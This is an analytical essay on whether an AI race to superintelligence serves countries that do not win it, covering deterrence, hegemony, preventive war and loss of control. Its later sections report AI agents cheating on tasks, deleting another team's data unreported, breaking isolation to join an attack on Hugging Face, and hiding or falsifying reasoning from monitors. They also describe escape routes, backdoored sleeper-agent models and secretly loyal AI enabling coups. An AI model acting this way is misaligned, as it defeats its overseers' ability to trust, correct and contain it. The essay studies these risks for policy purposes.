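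Fearon's argument gives convincing reason to doubt that any government could be confident of disarming China or Russia. It is less reassuring about safety, because a frightened country could take very dangerous steps to protect its deterrent. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes several. A government that feared the assassination of its leaders could let more people order a launch. It could also build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps telling it not to, or threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Each step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, and most of the victims would be in countries that had no part in the race.

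### Countries without nuclear weapons

Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence holds, the winner won't rule the world but will be able to win smaller wars almost anywhere outside the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. If the US lost the race to China, for example, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Vietnam and the Philippines would therefore lose much more than the US itself.

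The same would be true of small countries on bad terms with Washington if the US won. Fearon agrees that the first country to use advanced AI well in battle might seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, much as Azerbaijan used drones to help take Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will eventually favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors and drones can detect them. But a small country would benefit from this only if another country or company were willing to sell it the drones.

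Some of these countries might decide they need their own nuclear weapons. If the winner could conquer North Korea's non-nuclear neighbours but not North Korea itself, every government would have a strong reason to follow North Korea's example.

### Could the winner stay ahead?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether any country could get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others. It treats AI progress as a series of levels, whereas supporters of racing tend to imagine a single step that makes its owner unbeatable. A country with level 30 AI might well defeat one with level 15 AI, but it might have no decisive advantage over one with level 29 AI. Being first would then matter much less than being far ahead, and rivals have several ways to stop a gap from growing.

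A rival could catch up by stealing a trained model. It would get the result of years of work at once, though it would still need enough chips and skill to use the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five can withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. Distillation also helps rivals catch up. And because each improvement at the frontier tends to cost more than the last, followers may find it easier to catch up than leaders do to pull away.

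An intelligence explosion could overcome these obstacles by widening the leader's advantage faster than rivals could close it by stealing or copying its AI, especially if the leader had far more chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but reply that AI improving so fast would be harder to control, and that a country would not gain dominance if it lost control of its AI.

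If the winner did get a year or two ahead, it would have to decide how to use the lead. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern expects other countries to start crash programmes once the US shows that AGI is possible, helped by knowing that it works and roughly how. The US could try to wreck their projects by hacking, get the United Nations to ban them and bomb any that continued, sell China access to placate it, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern asks supporters of the race which they would choose and why a real government would go through with it. He won't accept the answer that the AI will think of something, because it may propose a plan that the government has already refused to carry out.

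Aschenbrenner's partial answer is to offer China a share of the benefits in return for staying behind. But if China refused, the US would have to choose between letting it catch up and using force.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States faced this choice when it was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) credits the bomb with giving the US unparalleled influence, but the US achieved surprisingly little against the Soviet Union while it held the monopoly.

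American leaders, including James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. But when Byrnes met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945, Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded almost nothing. In 1946 the US proposed to give up its bombs once an international authority had control of nuclear technology everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while the US still had the weapons. Communists completed their takeover of Eastern Europe by seizing power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they could not carry atomic bombs. He also supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade the following May.

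The bomb may have prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The US cut its armed forces from about twelve million people to under two million within two years of the war's end, and the Soviet army did not invade, though historians still disagree about whether Stalin ever meant to. The order the US built in Western Europe and Japan owed at least as much to American money, troops and markets as to the bomb. Many Western European governments wanted the Americans to stay, which is why the historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation".

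The monopoly gave the US so little control partly because the US had few bombs, only about a dozen in 1947. The threat was also out of proportion to most disputes, so Stalin could reasonably doubt that Truman would destroy Moscow over who governed Prague. A few Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build up its own arsenal. Gwern writes that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once, and that this could in theory have preserved American supremacy but was never going to happen.

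The monopoly also ended before 1953, the year American intelligence had thought most likely for the first Soviet bomb. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped Soviet scientists, whose first bomb closely followed an American design. The two countries then built thousands of weapons each. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and even.

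The nuclear monopoly is only a rough guide to AI. An atomic bomb was useful for destroying cities and not much else. A country with a large lead in AI could apply pressure in small doses, for instance by disabling a tax office or a port for a week, and such threats would be much easier to believe, so an AI monopoly could be more useful for coercion than the nuclear one was. But Truman also held back because he and most Americans didn't want to fight a war to keep their lead. A future president with a temporary lead in AI might feel the same, which would give rivals time to catch up.

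### Does a dominant state keep the peace?

Even if a winner could dominate, other countries might not mind so long as it kept order. Scholars of international relations have argued for half a century about hegemonic stability theory, which holds that the world is more open and orderly when one state is much stronger than the rest.

The idea began with the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because no country led the world economy. Britain no longer could, and the US was not yet willing. Some country had to keep buying other countries' goods, keep lending when times were bad, and rescue banks in a panic. Instead, every government looked after itself, and all of them became poorer as a result.

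A very large state may provide order because it gets so much of the benefit. Suppose that protecting the world's shipping costs 10 and produces benefits worth 50. A country that receives 5% of the benefits gains 2.5, so it won't pay for the protection alone. One that receives 40% gains 20 and will pay even if nobody else contributes, so small countries get safe shipping without paying.

Robert Gilpin, a political scientist at Princeton, gave a less benign version of the theory in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, the dominant state sets rules that suit itself, and others obey partly because they benefit and partly because they have to. Dominance doesn't last, because the costs of keeping order rise while technology spreads to other countries. Eventually a challenger becomes strong enough to demand new rules, and historically a great war has often settled the dispute.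 On this view, a winner would keep the peace only while it stayed far ahead, and the most dangerous time would be when it began to lose its lead.

Robert Keohane, who gave the theory its name, replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that countries can cooperate without a dominant state. American power had helped create institutions for trade and finance after 1945, but governments kept using them when American dominance weakened in the 1970s. The institutions made agreements easier to reach and cheating easier to detect. Duncan Snidal added in 1985 that a few large states could share the work of keeping order. He also pointed out that a dominant state might make weak ones contribute to an order that mainly served the strong.

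The historical evidence is thin, since the theory rests mainly on Britain in the nineteenth century and the US after 1945. The years after the Soviet collapse are the closest precedent for what Amodei has called an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep their advantage permanently. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American dominance was peaceful because no great power could hope to challenge it. No great powers fought each other in those years. However, Nuno Monteiro calculated in 2011 that the US had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended, mostly against much weaker countries, so people in places like Baghdad and Belgrade did not share in that peace.

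Superintelligence could also weaken the dominant state's reason to provide order. Britain protected shipping because its economy depended on trade, and the US helped rebuild Europe partly because it wanted customers and allies. A winner whose robots made almost everything at home would have less to lose if other countries collapsed. It would probably still work hard to stop threats that could reach it, such as engineered diseases or rival AI projects, but it would have much less reason to stop a civil war in central Africa or a banking crisis in Argentina.

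### Could fear of losing start a war?

The argument so far has assumed that somebody wins, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons for a rival to attack before the race is over. If superintelligence would let the US disarm China, China's leaders should see an American project as a threat to their survival, just as Americans would if the positions were reversed. China might attack data centres and chip factories while it still could, perhaps by hacking or with conventional missiles, and hope that the US would not risk nuclear war by retaliating.

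Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it can't steal American models. If it can steal them, it keeps pace and the US gains no decisive lead. Katzke and Futerman think the US could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. The US might keep its progress secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough not to attack, but the race would then be so close that neither side could slow down for safety.

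A country that isn't racing could be the first to be attacked. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Researchers at RAND have taken the danger seriously but doubt that such an attack is likely. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study when states might fight either to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find that much depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, explains the grounds for doubt in the Perry World House volume:

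- Deterrence usually works. Governments have always had plenty of enemies, yet wars between states are rare, because leaders avoid risks that they know are large.
- The American AI industry is big and spread out. A few small attacks would not stop it, and an attack large enough to do so could bring nuclear retaliation.
- China might prefer to let the US go first, learn from it by spying, and then put the technology to better use. Attacking American companies would spoil that plan.
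- Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, or use it effectively.

Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This reason is weaker now that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal has published a warning about an intelligence explosion.

Mueller's reasons make a large strike seem unlikely, but they apply less well to sabotage that the victim can't trace. He recognises this and also mentions Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought waiting would be worse. A country losing the AI race might likewise accept heavy damage to its own AI industry if it could do more harm to the leader's. He adds that a winner could also attack to stop others from catching up, which is one of the options on Gwern's list.

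All of this depends on what leaders believe, and they could be wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government during an imagined AGI crisis. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Mueller therefore advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI would do for it. But supporters of racing have to convince their own government that coming first is decisive, and Chinese officials can read the essays in which they argue this.

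### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this fear as a deterrent. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state seemed close to building superintelligence on its own, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks if that failed, and by bombing data centres only as a last resort. Since every government would know this, none would make the attempt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal, arguing that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning its lead into permanent dominance.

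For many non-winners, this would be better than a race, because nobody would dominate and smaller countries could still play the great powers off against each other. But only states that can break into or bomb a foreign data centre would have a veto, and the rest would have to live with the consequences, including a longer wait for any medicines that superintelligence might have discovered.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but doubt that it would stay stable. As AI companies became better at stopping hackers and spies, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was training inside. Better chips and algorithms would also gradually reduce the need for huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. All the important governments would also have to understand the arrangement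 and believe in it, and in a crisis one of them might not. On the other hand, even a temporary pause would give researchers more time to make AI safe, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

Others would rather make attacks pointless than threaten to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the US to prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever gets it first, by making its AI industry harder to disable and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons. Many other countries could copy part of this approach. Even a country that can't sabotage a Chinese data centre, such as Estonia, can keep backups of its government's records and make sure its power stations run without the internet.

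### The wrong size of lead

The US would need a very large lead to enforce safety rules on the world, which is one way an American victory is supposed to protect everyone. With a lead of a few months, the US could ask China to accept inspections, but China could refuse and keep working, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 when the US proposed international control of atomic energy. The US would have no more power to impose order than it has now, and it would have frightened China into trying harder.

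If the US had a larger lead but nuclear deterrence still held, it could force its rules on most countries, with the main exceptions being China, Russia and the other nuclear powers. The US might be able to close an AI laboratory in Malaysia but not one in Beijing, even though the Beijing laboratory would be far more likely to build a dangerous superintelligence. Small countries would lose much of their freedom from coercion and gain little safety.

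Only a decisive lead would let the US enforce rules on everyone, but it would also deprive other countries of most of their means of resisting bad rules. They could no longer threaten to fight, and threats to develop rival AI or withhold trade would have little effect. They would depend on the American government's restraint, whether voluntary or imposed by American voters and courts.

Supporters of racing might hope for a winner strong enough to stop dangerous projects but still dependent on other countries. The US was in roughly that position in Western Europe after 1945, when it needed bases, allies and customers. But it had no such power over the Soviet Union, which was the next country to build an atomic bomb. A lead in AI would also be hard to keep at the right size. If progress is slow, rivals catch up, and if AI improves itself quickly, the leader may soon no longer depend on other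 countries. Katzke and Futerman point out that the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would also leave the winner the least time to learn how to control its AI.

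## Would the winner keep control of its own AI?

A race to superintelligence rewards speed, and a developer can come first without knowing how to control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues write that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. Coming first therefore doesn't show that a developer was careful, and may even be slight evidence that it was careless, because skipping tests saves time.

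If the winner lost control of its AI, people everywhere could suffer. A reactor accident does its worst damage near the reactor, but an escaped AI could copy itself to computers in any country. People in Peru or Nigeria would face the same AI as people in California, even if their countries had stayed out of the race. They would have had no vote on whether to build it and no chance to see the safety tests.

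### How control could fail

Developers train AI systems largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system when its behaviour gets good results. Rendall and colleagues point out that this method teaches a system what to do but leaves its developers largely ignorant of why it does it. One model might answer honestly because it has acquired something like a preference for honesty, and another because it has learned that graders check its answers. Their behaviour would differ only when nobody was checking. Testing helps less than it used to, because the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

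A misaligned superintelligence could be dangerous without being conscious or hating people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no risk of being switched off, so an AI might seek these things whatever its ultimate goal. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose nest lies where an engineer, who has nothing against ants, wants to build a hydroelectric dam.

Unplugging the system would probably not work for long. It could spread copies of itself, break into important computer systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests the system might also send its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that was badly losing the race would be an obvious choice, so a race that leaves some countries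 desperate would make it easier for an escaped AI to find human allies.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though an AI could seek power and fail to get it. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be very confident either that such AI posed a large threat to human existence or that it posed none.

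The winner would also have to keep control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the danger could return at many stages, including long after the first AGI. If each new generation of AI brought a 2% chance of losing control, the chance of losing it within ten generations would be about 18%. Humans could also lose control while every AI system kept following its instructions. Companies and ministries might hand one decision after another to AI because their competitors were doing so, until no human could change the overall direction.

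### An arms race or a suicide race?

Rendall and colleagues set out three dangers for a country that races to superintelligence. It might lose, it might provoke a war, or humans might lose control of AI. The first two also arose in earlier arms races and are familiar to analysts of international relations, who usually assume that some human government will come out on top. If superintelligence escaped control, the AI could come out on top instead, and the US and China would both be non-winners.

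Max Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" because he thinks both sides lose as soon as either one wins, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so trying to beat China makes no sense. Tegmark says his objection to the entente holds "irrespective of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences". Whether people despise or admire the Chinese government, they should want neither country to build an AI that nobody could control.

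His alternative relies on governments' self-interest. No government wants a company in its territory to build something that could overthrow it, so each has a reason to impose binding safety standards at home, whatever its rivals do. Companies could still develop AI tools that people can control, including ones that discover medicines, and non-winners could buy or copy them.

This argument works only if the chance of losing control is high. If it were 95%, nobody should want to win, but at 5% winning might still be much better than losing, and the contest would be an arms race with an extra hazard. Rendall and colleagues argue only that racing raises the risk, that human extinction is among the possible results, and that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. Their case for caution could therefore hold even if Tegmark were too pessimistic.

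### How much safety can a lead buy?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes that the US get far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead and use the time for alignment. A simple model shows how much alignment work this might allow. Suppose that the US is six months ahead and that AI progress is proportional to the computing power devoted to it. If American developers put all their computing power into alignment, China catches up in six months. If they put in half, China catches up in a year, and if they put in a fifth, it takes two and a half years. In each case, the American developers complete as much alignment work before losing the lead as all their computers could do in six months. Spreading the work out gives people longer to think, but the models become more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, in the meantime.

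The real figure could be higher, because developers with seven times as much computing power as their rivals might be able to give away much of it and still keep pace. It could also be close to zero if theft wiped out the lead. Aschenbrenner himself warns that if China stole an American model and was less cautious, it could go through the intelligence explosion faster and overtake the US. Nobody knows whether six months of work would be enough.

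Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe a good argument for leaving most research on controlling AI until late. Findings about today's models may not apply to much more capable ones, so researchers may need to study those directly. Very capable AI could also do much of the research, and thousands of such systems could achieve more in a few months than people could in years now. A country that had raced to that point and was still ahead could use its lead to do this work.

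People would be relying on AI systems whose honesty was in doubt to do safety research. If a model proposed a way to make its successor safe, someone would have to check the proposal, and might understand it less well than the model did. Racing would also leave less time to develop methods for checking, and would make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on those methods together.

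### Who would choose to slow down?

A developer with a lead won't necessarily use it to slow down. If it does, it will see at once that rivals are getting closer, but it may never know whether slowing down prevented an accident.

In 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention reports that it never kept the promise. But in an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) writes that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Companies do sometimes give up time for safety, but a delay to one model is much less than Aschenbrenner's plan would need.

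The US government could order a pause, but its record gives little reason to expect one. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 a purge of recently hired federal employees removed most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety.

Even a company willing to pause would risk being overtaken by its American competitors. The US is six to nine months ahead of China, but the leading American companies are closer than that to each other. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists five new models from OpenAI and Google dated between 10 and 18 November. Unreleased models may be further apart, but a company that stopped for six months could expect American competitors to pass it long before any Chinese company did. It would lose customers, investors and probably some of its best researchers, while the US as a whole advanced almost as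 fast as before. Formal models of races also predict this pressure to cut back on safety.

More competitors also mean more chances for somebody to make a bad decision. If five American developers could each build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 90% chance of correctly deciding to wait, the chance that all five wait is only 59%. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides for everyone.

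The US could therefore use its lead to slow down only if one rule bound all its companies. Some of the people running them now seem to agree. Mills reports that Sam Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". They could slow their own companies tomorrow, but they ask for a common limit instead, which suggests that it is hard for one company to slow down alone.

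### How well do developers control AI now?

Gray Swan, a security company, has measured how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

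| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan may also have a conflict of interest because it sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. But no plausible error could explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The open-weight models in the middle of the table matter most to countries outside the race, because they are the ones those countries can run without anyone's permission.

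Other tests also found cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute ran models through cybersecurity exercises and looked for actions that the rules prohibited. It did not prompt any of them to cheat. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute treats its rates as minimums because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

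The worst known incident happened outside these tests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another in July, although they were supposed to be isolated, and that 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A winner would probably use very large numbers of agents together, so it matters whether bad behaviour spreads among them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat only partly helped,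 as 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid's experiments made cheating easy and rewarding, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cheat at work. But the experiments show that detecting cheating may come too late if other agents have already seen it. If a winner gave a million research tasks to agents that cheated as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra, around 8,000 of the results would involve cheating, and other agents would be reading them.

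The most capable unreleased models may be harder to control than the public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. The companies had found these models difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

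Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of employees agree. Some sources think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies did not dismiss the concern. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

Staff have also discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies. This could be bad for non-winners. They would have less access to the best AI, and because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as Anthropic told Mills, they would still be exposed if it escaped.

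### From cheating to losing control

None of these models is a superintelligence, and cheating to improve a score falls far short of trying to take over the world. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes 25 cases in which agents both overstepped their authority and deceived people. No agent in these cases managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. METR also judged that agents could not yet run copies of themselves in a way that would survive a determined effort to shut them down. It compiled the cases before the Hugging Face attack, so that judgement may already be a little dated.

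The evidence shows that developers cannot yet reliably train an AI to pursue the intended goal, and that they don't always manage to contain it when it pursues another. A winner would need to do both with a far more capable system. A cheating rate doesn't show what goals such a system would pursue, or whether the rate would rise or fall as AI improved.

Good results are also hard to interpret. Anthropic warns in an account of its own safety audits that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, and that a simulated workplace is never a perfect copy of a real one. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs, perhaps because OpenAI trained it well, or perhaps because it is better than other models at detecting tests. For a system that could defeat its developers, knowing which explanation is right would matter more than the rate itself.

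Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, has long argued that failures of this kind could grow into a takeover. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he warned that training rewards what people can measure, which can diverge from what they want. Training may also produce systems that seek influence, because doing well in training would help them gain it.

### The case for optimism

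In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make one of the best arguments that developers will keep control. They point out that parents and teachers shape children fairly well without being able to see inside a child's brain or rerun a childhood. Developers can read and change every number in a model, test it in millions of situations, and restore an earlier version and try again when something goes wrong. Belrose and Pope also expect models to learn ordinary human values early in training, because those values appear everywhere in human writing and are simpler than many things the models learn later. They consider an AI takeover a small risk but one worth considering.

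Some of the 2026 results fit this view. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while the rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. Such large differences between models from the same company suggest that cheating isn't an inevitable result of making AI more capable, and better training may remove much of it.

Other results are less encouraging. Reading every number in a model is of limited use if nobody understands what most of them mean, and repeated testing is less informative when the model can recognise the tests. Faisal also cites research Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. An optimist can reply that Anthropic found the problem in the laboratory, where developers ought to find such problems.

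This kind of optimism depends on trial and error. Developers need time to notice a failure, understand it and correct it before they build something much more powerful, and the early failures have to be small enough to survive. Planned Obsolescence's *the hugging face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators of the July attack, calls it a major warning that "might be the last one we get". Someone could believe everything in Belrose and Pope's essay and still want AI development to go more slowly, because each extra month would allow more of this correction.

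### Would a careful leader make everyone safer?

If someone is going to build superintelligence regardless, non-winners should hope it is someone careful. A developer that tests for months and stops when it finds deception is safer for them than one that does neither. This is the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's safety argument, and it holds even for people who dislike the United States.

This argument supports a win by the most careful developer, however, and nationality is a poor guide to which developer that is. American models came both first and last in Gray Swan's ranking, and two of them did worse than every open-weight model. An American win could be a win for OpenAI or for SpaceXAI, and a Kenyan who accepted the argument would want to know which. A careful company may also become less careful to win, and it may push its rivals to hurry. Its victory makes people safer only if the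 harm from these effects is smaller than the benefit of having it in front.

A leader could help more directly by sharing what it learns, since no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. If one country found a reliable way to align AI and published it, others would have good reason to adopt it. Poorer countries that run their own models would also benefit, without paying for the research.

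AI safety methods may be harder to share than locks for nuclear weapons. The US could describe a lock without revealing how to build a better bomb, but a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes the model more useful, perhaps for military purposes. A company might keep such a technique secret for that reason, or because it was commercially valuable. Even if the technique were shared, a developer three months behind and trying to catch up would be unlikely to use it if it added three months to training.

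Developers can share safety knowledge before anyone wins the race. Rendall and colleagues want Chinese experts brought into existing international forums on AI safety now, so that whoever builds superintelligence is more likely to know how to align it. A safety method discovered in Beijing could protect people in San Francisco if American developers heard about it early enough and took the time to use it.

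## Whose interests and values would the winner's AI serve?

If a developer learned to control superintelligence, the system would help whoever had the authority to instruct it, whether that was a president, a general or the head of a company. That person's intentions would then matter more. Someone in Peru would no longer face a runaway AI, but might still be subject to one that obeyed a tyrant.

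### Why rulers need other people

Rulers need thousands of people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Refusals by civilian officials matter too. In 1972, John Dean, President Nixon's White House lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and, with the Treasury secretary's support, did nothing. If an AI that obeyed the White House had been running the tax service, it could have started the audits immediately.

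Aschenbrenner fears that obedient robots would free dictators from this check, but the same could happen in a democracy. It could also begin well before any army has robots, because reading tax returns, choosing whom to prosecute and drafting orders need only software. A government could use that software to replace the officials who might object.

Human refusal often fails to stop an order from being carried out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese army removed him and sent the troops anyway. An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders might be more dependable than an officer who fears for his family. But someone has to choose to train it that way, and the leaders who most need restraining have the strongest reason not to.

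### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that a handful of people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

One way the winner's AI could serve a single leader is by being openly loyal to them. For example, a president might have military robots built to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions, even illegal ones. This could look like ordinary military discipline at first, but if the president lost an election and told the robots to surround Congress, they would obey.

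The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers with access to training, could build a model that behaved normally in every test but would help them when the chance came. If the government then put that model in its weapons, the conspirators would control those weapons. Because AI would help build its successors, the model could also pass its secret loyalty on to them.

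Researchers have already built crude versions of such models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A year later, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A foreign ministry that rents an American model has the same limited access.

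Finally, a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons while everyone else had something much weaker. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping frontier models in-house for safety reasons, which would make this easier because few outsiders would know what the strongest AI could do.

With any of these advantages, the group might take command of a largely automated army or hack into it. It might weaken the courts, the press and elections until nobody could remove it from power, as elected leaders in several countries have done without AI. Or it might build weapons in automated factories, although a private army would be hard to hide.

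Coups almost never succeed in rich, long-established democracies, but plotters have so far needed many accomplices, any of whom might refuse or talk. That record is still a fairly good guide, because no country has yet replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI. It would become less reliable as that happened.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards to restore the need for many people's agreement. AI companies would publish rules on legitimate uses, train models to refuse to help with a coup, keep records of what insiders ask for, and let outsiders look for secret loyalties. The companies would also give several independent groups access to their strongest systems. Governments would require official AI to obey the law rather than any particular official, and would buy critical systems from more than one supplier so that a single company's hidden loyalty could not spread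 through the whole state.

Racing makes some of these safeguards harder to adopt. A country worried about Chinese spies will want fewer people near its best models, fewer outside auditors and perhaps one heavily guarded site. A government can reduce this conflict by giving auditors and opposition politicians security clearances, but officials in a hurry will be tempted to treat every additional person with access as a security risk.

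### Amodei's ranking of dangerous actors

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei lists the actors he most fears would use powerful AI to seize or keep power. He puts them in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is second in AI, is an autocracy and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. So few people can operate AI tools that leaders might get around the safeguards that stop armies and spies from turning on citizens.
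3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres, whose governments could seize the machines but could not develop frontier models themselves.
4. AI companies, which have the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

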